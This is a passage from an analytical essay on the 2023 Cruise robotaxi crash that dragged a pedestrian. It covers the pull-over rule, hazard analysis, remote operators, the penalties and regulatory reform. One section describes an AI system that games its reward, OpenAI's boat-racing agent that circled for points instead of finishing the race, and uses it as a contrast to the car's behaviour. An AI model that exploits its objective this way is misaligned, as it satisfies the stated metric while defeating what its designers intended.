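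The formula leaves out the option that Koopman favours, which is to wait just long enough for someone to look. Suppose that this short wait costs *b* when nobody is trapped, and that the person looking notices a trapped pedestrian with probability *d*. If the car moves whenever that person sees nobody, looking first is better than moving at once when

*p* · *d* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *b*

Suppose again that the chance is 1 per cent and the harm is 1,000, and that stopping for half a minute in a city lane causes a harm of 0.5. The check is then worth making even if the person looking would notice only one trapped pedestrian in 20. On the fast road, where the same half-minute might cause a harm of 5, they would have to notice about half. These figures are also invented, but they show why a short check is much easier to justify than a long wait, since it removes much of the risk and causes only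 a fraction of the harm that comes from staying stopped in the road.

On 2 October the chance that someone was under the car was far above 1 per cent. The software had just braked for an object it presumed to be a person, and it had lost track of a pedestrian in the next lane about two seconds earlier. As far as the published text shows, it did not treat either fact as a reason for doubt. It wrongly recorded a side impact, and the pull-over rule then treated the person as certainly out of the way, which amounts to setting *p* at zero.

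So the rule was at least partly to blame, because it let cars start pulling over based on one unconfirmed estimate of where a person was. Allowing cars to pull over after collisions was not the fault, since that is often the right thing to do.

### Harm without a broken part

Koopman's term for the car's weakness, "functional insufficiency", comes from the safety standard ISO 21448. That standard covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed sensor or code that does not meet its specification. In ISO 21448, "triggering conditions" are the circumstances that bring out the remaining hazards.

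The standard recognises two kinds of functional insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a lidar that can't detect the road next to the bumper. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as a rule that doesn't cover an uncertain location. The Cruise car had both, and a person low on the ground in front of it was the triggering condition that exposed both.

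On this view, a developer could reduce the risk both by improving the sensing, which would make misreadings rarer, and by making the rule more cautious, which would make each misreading less dangerous. A developer who follows the standard has to look for both kinds of insufficiency and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The mislabelled lane edge doesn't fit this division as well, because it was an error in the data.

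Testing each part against its specification would not have found the problem, because the specification was part of it. Koopman instead recommends traditional hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and resolve every item before it can happen on a public road. He doesn't know whether Cruise had listed this hazard and accepted it or had never listed it. This matters for blame, because accepting the hazard would have been a judgement about risk, possibly a bad one, while missing it would point to a weakness in the method.

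A team can have a good reason not to predict how a person will move through the air after a car hits her, but Koopman argues that hazard analysis should still require some response, such as slowing down near a likely collision. By the same reasoning, engineers can require a car that has lost track of a person after an impact to stay still, even if they have no reliable way to detect someone underneath it.

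### Did the car follow its objective too literally?

The dragging partly resembles a well-known problem in artificial intelligence, in which a system meets its objective as literally stated but in a way its designers did not want. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, a program learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race, because circling earned more points. The Cruise car was likewise heading for a state its designers called a "minimal risk condition", and it caused severe harm on the way there.

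The two cases have little in common beyond the name. The boat program found by trial and error a behaviour that nobody had written down, whereas Cruise's engineers specified the pull-over and the car carried it out as written. The boat program had accurate information about its game, and the flaw was in what it earned points for. The car acted on false information, and with correct information it would have stayed still under the same rule.

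Nothing in the published record suggests that training rewarded the car for clearing the lane. Exponent describes the collision response as a series of thresholds, categories and severity levels, which is conventional engineering. Other parts of the software did use machine learning, and one of them may have failed on input unlike its training examples, as machine learning typically does. Koopman infers that the training data did not include pictures of legs sticking out from under the car, so the software did not recognise them when a camera recorded them. That is a different problem from exploiting a badly chosen reward.

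The people who designed the rule may offer a better parallel. Blocked lanes had led to 911 calls, complaints from the fire department and hostile public hearings, but nobody had yet been trapped under a robotaxi. A team trying to reduce blocked lanes might well have increased the danger to a trapped person, which nobody was measuring. No published document confirms that this happened.

### Nobody in the driver's seat

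Koopman also argues that Cruise took the safety driver out of its cars too early, for business and publicity reasons. This argument does not depend on whether the car's reading of the situation or its pull-over rule was worse, because a safety driver could have overridden both. He thinks a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging, and might have slowed the car before it reached the pedestrian.

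The timing supports him, because the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and nobody could have reacted to that movement before it began. But a safety driver would have seen the Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. A driver who took the two to three seconds Exponent allows would have pressed the brake between 0.9 seconds before the robotaxi's impact and 0.1 seconds after it, and could have kept it pressed.

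A person in the car could also have called for help. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did.

Safety drivers only partly solve the problem, because people who watch a machine drive well for hours stop paying attention. Federal investigators found that the safety driver of an Uber test car was looking at her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A company that wants to run a driverless service must also remove the driver at some point. Keeping one for longer would probably not have revealed such a rare defect. Koopman's stronger evidence is that Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency crews, which he counts as a warning that the cars were not ready to drive alone.

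Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, focuses on the people who help the cars remotely. In Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, an interview transcript, she says that remote operations have been "completely unregulated" and cites the Cruise crash as an example. She considers the cars far from autonomous, because teams in remote centres interpret signs for them and tell them where to go. Her point about regulation is sound, but the dragging is a poor example of it, because the car sent a request for help and then moved without waiting for an answer, so the remote staff had no chance to prevent it.

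Waiting would not have guaranteed a good decision either. Koopman imagines the car asking permission and an operator in Arizona telling it that it could pull to the side. The operator then ignores the sights and sounds of the dragging until the car shuts itself down. Koopman asks how many people would hold that operator completely blameless. He uses the example to argue that remote staff have a safety role, whatever the industry calls it, but the example is also a reason not to rely on a quick human approval.

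### What operators do now

Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car also tried to pull over with something attached to it, in this case a metal barrier rather than a person. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Aleksandar Bauranov, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) reports that the car hit the barrier while turning and the barrier hooked onto it. As the car tried to pull over, it pushed the barrier along and scraped five parked vehicles.

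Bauranov adds that NHTSA's incident database shows robotaxis still moving after they hit cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He gives no count and describes no individual report of this kind, so it is hard to tell how many resemble the Cruise case. Some of the cars may have driven on because they never detected the collision, which is a different problem from the one Koopman describes, where a car detects the contact and moves anyway.

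The fullest public account of current practice comes from letters that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. He had asked seven companies about their remote staff, but not directly about what a car does after hitting someone. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise and that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request. The table gives the answers from six of the companies, except for Waymo's fallback, which comes from Markey's report.

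| Company | What remote staff can do | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | No fallback described |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | The car moves to a safe position or keeps the one it has, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The car comes to a "safe state" |
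| Tesla | Nudge the car a short distance, or as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph | No fallback described |
| Waymo | Give advice; a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, so far used only in training | The car typically pulls over to the side |

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla don't describe a way to detect a person or animal under the vehicle, or a rule that a human must check before the vehicle moves after contact. They may still have such rules. Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro and Tesla withheld some details as confidential or proprietary, and Motional offered more information on request. Waymo has a specialised team in the United States whose duties include responding to collisions, but in describing the team, Waymo doesn't say whether a car has to wait for them.

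A car that asks for help may also act before the help arrives. According to Waymo's letter, its software keeps making decisions while a request is open and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has answered. This is efficient when a car needs to get around a parked van. After a collision with a person, however, it would repeat the sequence of 2 October, unless Waymo has a separate rule for such cases.

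Tesla's arrangement carries a different risk, because its remote operators can take direct control to move a car promptly out of "a compromising position" without waiting for first responders or Tesla's field staff. They can drive it at up to 10 mph, which is faster than the 7.7 mph the Cruise car reached while dragging the pedestrian. The safeguards Tesla names include a stationary start, a good connection and a healthy vehicle, but not a check for people around or underneath the car.

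*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, drew on the letters and found no federal standards for remote assistance. It criticizes slow connections, with average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Once a car has stopped after a collision, a third of a second hardly matters compared with whether the car stays still and how carefully somebody looks.

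The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also found that cars often pull over when they cannot reach their remote staff in time. This is sensible when a car loses its phone signal, but after a collision it could defeat a human check, because a crash that damaged the car's antenna might trigger the movement the check was meant to prevent. A safe rule would need an exception for a car that may have hit someone, keeping it where it is until a person arrives, at least where traffic allows.

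A human check can also fail. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

Bauranov proposes handling such repeated failures as aviation does. Congress would let NHTSA issue a directive describing an unsafe behaviour, and every operator would have to test for it and show by a deadline that its fleet was free of it. Operators would choose the method. NHTSA's existing recall power works on one design at a time, so the Cruise recall did not require any other company to find out what its cars would do with a person underneath.

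## Penalties, the end of Cruise and changes to the rules

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in public penalties after the crash, all for what it told regulators or left out rather than for how the car drove.

| Case | Date | Payment | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC settlement | 20 June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding a full account for 15 days |
| NHTSA consent order | 26 September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two incomplete crash reports |
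| Justice Department agreement | 14 November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record given to NHTSA |

### Why Cruise raised its offer to the CPUC

In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for misleading the commission and the public. The main charge came under Rule 1.1 of the commission's rules of procedure, which forbids anyone doing business with the commission from misleading it "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law". The commission interprets the rule to cover omitting essential facts, and it does not have to prove intent.

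In a motion of 5 January 2024, Cruise (2024) proposed a settlement instead and asked for mediation and a delay to the case. It offered $75,000, more data on collisions and on stops that blocked traffic, and copies of whatever it sent the DMV about getting its permits back. Robert Mason, the administrative law judge, refused mediation a week later. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), he wrote that Cruise was the only party, so it "would, in effect, be negotiating against and with itself". He also asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500.

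The two sums correspond to different sections of the Public Utilities Code, applied to the same 15 days.

| Section | Maximum per offence | Over 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5411, fines on passenger carriers | $5,000 | $75,000 |
| 5378(b), a penalty instead of losing the permit | $7,500 | $112,500 |
| 2107, penalties on public utilities | $100,000 | $1.5 million |

Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, raised the offer to $112,500 during the hearing on 6 February, "in order to put this matter behind us". Local News Matters reports that Mason compared Cruise's behaviour to that of Eddie Haskell, a television character who told half the truth with a wide smile. Its reporter considered the offer of data nearly worthless because the CPUC could have got the same information by asking. That undervalues a standing duty to report, since a regulator can't ask about an incident it doesn't know about.

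The CPUC called $112,500 the maximum penalty, according to Claims Journal (2024), but it was the maximum only under section 5378(b). Fortune (2024) had mentioned a possible $1.5 million, depending on how the rules were read. Cruise had a reasonable argument against the higher figure, because section 2107 applies where the law provides no other penalty, and the law has separate penalties for passenger carriers.

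San Francisco opposed the settlement. The SFMTA wanted Cruise to acknowledge what had happened, and wanted standards for giving the CPUC complete video and audio after a crash. It asked the commission to gather more evidence or hold the hearing it had planned. Mason accepted the modified settlement anyway, in a decision that the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) dates to 20 June. The 6 March date in The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* is the day Cruise replied to the city's objections.

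Mason reasoned that a settlement would free the CPUC's staff for oversight and spare them "potentially protracted litigation" (*Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*, IoT World Today, 2024). In February he had told Cruise that he did not expect protracted litigation, because the facts were "pretty much straightforward". SFist (2024) criticised the commission for relying on a report that Cruise had paid for. Kong had sworn that Alvarado told her the car had "immediately stopped", a claim that a hearing could have tested but the settlement left unresolved.

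Cruise's new reporting duties were more useful than the fine. Cruise had to send collision reports modelled on the DMV's form to the CPUC and NHTSA at the same time, and to report each month on every car that entered a minimal risk condition and obstructed traffic. The collision reporting requirement closed a gap that had mattered in October 2023, when Cruise believed that the DMV's form, which includes a written narrative, applied only to cars on a testing permit.

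### NHTSA's consent order

In its *Consent Order*, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its one-day and ten-day reports. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million within 30 days but did not admit in the order that it had known.

In return, NHTSA released Cruise and its current and former staff from civil penalties over every report the company had filed under the Standing General Order up to that date. These included four reports on other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries. Cruise had left necessary details about the automated system and the incident out of these four reports, and had later amended them. The October reports were therefore not the only ones with such gaps, though four reports are too few to prove a habit.

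The order was to run for two years, and NHTSA could extend it for a third. Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting, including ways to make sure that its accounts described what the ADS had done. Every 90 days it also had to report:

- the number of cars it ran and the miles they drove, by zip code;
- significant software updates;
- known traffic violations;
- the benchmarks it used to judge whether its driving was safe enough.

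The order's last requirement was that Cruise tell NHTSA which results it needed before it could maintain or expand its service, and which results would force it to cut back. GM's representatives had to attend the quarterly meetings. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service less than three months after the order took effect, so NHTSA had little time to learn from the reports.

### The criminal charge and the question of intent

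Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The company admitted the charge in a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under the agreement, prosecutors could take the charge to trial only if Cruise broke the terms within three years.

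Besides paying $500,000, Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it to the prosecutors every year. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available, and because the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. The Quinn Emanuel report therefore helped Cruise obtain leniency, although Cruise's admission in the case was harsher than anything in the report.

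Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Both statements can be true, but only if each is read narrowly.

The prosecutors had another ten months to gather evidence, and their charge concerned a written record, whereas Quinn Emanuel relied largely on the briefings and the video. "Influence" is also a broad word. Someone who describes the Nissan's part in detail but ends the account at the Cruise car's first contact with the pedestrian may intend to steer investigators towards the human driver without expecting to hide the dragging permanently.

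A company can also be criminally responsible for what an employee does on its behalf, even if its leaders never planned it. The prosecutors' announcement does not name anyone who had the required intent.

The admission is harder to reconcile with the firm's stronger claim that Cruise's employees tried in good faith to disclose the dragging. Some of them may have, but the company gave NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation.

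No court tested the admission. At a trial, Cruise could have pointed out that NHTSA received the Full Video almost an hour before the first report, and a jury might have wondered why anyone would try to obstruct an investigation with a report that the agency could already check against the video. But Cruise had reasons to avoid a trial. It needed its regulators' goodwill to return to the road, and $500,000 was cheap compared with a criminal trial. The admission is good evidence that the report was false and that prosecutors had a serious case, but weaker evidence of what any particular employee was thinking.

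### The pedestrian and the investors

The largest known payment went to the pedestrian. The full terms of her settlement with Cruise are private, but a source put the amount between $8 million and $12 million, and Fortune (2024) says it independently verified the source's account. Bloomberg Law's *GM’s Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (2024) also relies on an unnamed source, who said the two sides settled earlier that year. SFist gives only the bottom of the reported range, $8 million.

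Little is publicly known about the pedestrian's recovery. She had "multiple traumatic injuries", and a representative of Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital later said she had been discharged, though she could still have had a lasting disability. Cruise told Quartz that it hoped for "her continued recovery", but that phrase doesn't show how far she had recovered. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described her condition in May 2024 as unknown and noted that the authorities had not released her name.

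GM investors filed a separate proposed class action in federal court in Michigan, alleging that GM and Cruise had exaggerated what the cars could do without human help. Neither federal settlement resolved those claims. Cruise's admission would be of limited help to the investors because it concerned a report to NHTSA rather than a statement to the market. To prove securities fraud, they would also have to show that the defendants knew their statements were misleading or were reckless about whether they were.

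### Why GM closed the robotaxi service

Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with people behind the wheel. By June it had resumed testing in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, and GM had committed another $850 million. From September it also tested in the Bay Area, as Hope (2024) reported in *Cruise Fined $1.5M for Failing to Report Crash Details*. It had chosen Mountain View and Sunnyvale, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California.

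On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business. It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own and concentrate on driver assistance for cars that people buy.

Bauranov, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents the closure as the last in a series of events that began with the crash and the incomplete report. He concludes that one major robotaxi accident "can end a company".

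The crash and the penalties do not fully explain the end of Cruise. GM kept the company going for 14 months after the crash and put in new money during that time. The fines were also trivial for Cruise, which lost about $2.7 billion in 2023 according to GM's accounts. The three penalties together equalled roughly seven hours of those losses.

Cost was a real reason for GM to end Cruise's robotaxi work, and it predated the crash. Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in 2022, when its cars were driving and its permits were intact. Ford and Volkswagen closed their own self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable accident. GM might therefore have decided that robotaxis cost too much for too uncertain a return even without the crash.

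The change in competition is harder to separate from the crash. Until the suspension, Cruise and Waymo had the same permission to charge for rides across San Francisco. Operators reported more than two million driverless miles to the California Public Utilities Commission in the three months to May 2024, and Cruise could not have driven any of them. By November, Waymo was making more than 150,000 trips a week, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

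The competition that GM cited was partly a result of the crash and Cruise's response to it. Cruise lost a year to the suspension while its main rival expanded. The disclosure failures probably prolonged the suspension, because the DMV wanted more than a software fix before lifting it. The most plausible account is that the crash left Cruise, an expensive project that had been in a strong position, far behind.

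### What changed in the rules

The CPUC settlement and NHTSA's consent order are documented responses to this case, but they bound only Cruise. The rules that apply to every operator have a weaker connection to the case.

The closest match is a reporting rule that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2024) adopted that November. It requires all operators to report collisions to the CPUC and NHTSA within one day, a requirement similar to the one Cruise had accepted in June. This work began before the crash. When the CPUC approved the expansion in August 2023, it promised better data collection in response to complaints about stalled cars.

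California's legislature passed a law on driverless cars, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law. Companies must also give emergency services a way to speak to company staff and direct their cars away from an emergency area on request. These provisions address the older complaints from San Francisco's police and firefighters far more directly than they address the dragging.

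The DMV proposed a broad revision of its driverless rules in April 2025 and published an amended draft that December. The draft would let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, speed or operating area without suspending the whole permit. Without that power, the DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023. The draft would also require more data on system failures and immobilised cars.

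NHTSA's third amendment to the Standing General Order, in force since June 2025, loosened federal reporting rules by giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The amendment was part of a federal policy of reducing burdens on the industry and was not a response to Cruise.

A longer deadline can produce a better report, since engineers have more time to find out what happened. It would not have prevented the main omission in this case, because Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging before the company filed its first report.

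The CPUC's reporting rule, Assembly Bill 1777 and the amended Standing General Order deal with what companies report and how they work with police and firefighters, but none of them requires a car to stay still after it may have hit a person.

### Should robotaxi companies learn from crashes as airlines do?

Bauranov wants a system that would spread such a lesson to every operator. His model is the response to the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disabled the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots held the aircraft in a stall. Investigators spent two years looking for the wreck. After the crash, pilots around the world had to train for high-altitude stalls, Airbus replaced the sensors on two of its models, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icing conditions.

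Bauranov proposes safety directives that would apply to every operator. He also proposes a common classification of incidents, so that regulators can recognise the same failure at different companies. He would extend crash reporting to near misses, sensor failures and sudden takeovers by remote staff. Independent investigators would publish their analysis of the most significant cases. He also favours confidential reporting like the system that NASA has run for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, where people can report mistakes without fear of punishment.

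He thinks this would be easier for robotaxis than it was for aircraft. There are few operators, their cars record detailed evidence of every crash, and a company can send a software fix to its whole fleet at once. He describes the goal as "zero repeats."

After the recall of November 2023, regulators could have taken a simple first step by directing each company to place a dummy against the bumper or under the car and show that the car did not move. They would not have needed to see anyone's source code.

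One objection is that robotaxis have less in common with each other than airliners do. Airlines fly the same few models with pilots trained to common standards, so a lesson from one airline's crash often applies directly to another airline. Cruise's car moved because of the company's own collision categories and faulty map, and another company's software might fail in an entirely different way. In response, Bauranov proposes regulating what the car does rather than how its code works.

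The difficulty then becomes defining the unsafe behaviour. If a directive had covered only pedestrians lying in front of a car, the example Cruise gave in its recall report, Waymo could have complied fully and still pushed the metal barrier into five parked cars eight months later. A directive against any movement after contact would have covered both cases, but it would also have left cars blocking traffic after trivial bumps. Someone would have to decide how broadly to apply the lesson from one crash, and NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, by Bauranov's own figure.

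By his figures, Waymo provides more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides, so for now most of the possible repeats are Waymo's own, and sharing between companies would do little to prevent them. Sharing would mainly benefit newer entrants such as Tesla and Zoox, their passengers and the people around their cars. That is still a good reason to set up the system before those fleets grow.

Confidential reporting would not have solved the disclosure problem at Cruise, because its staff already had several ways to tell regulators about the dragging and a legal duty to describe it in writing. Independent investigators with direct access to the car's data would have helped more, since they would not have depended on the company to point out what mattered.
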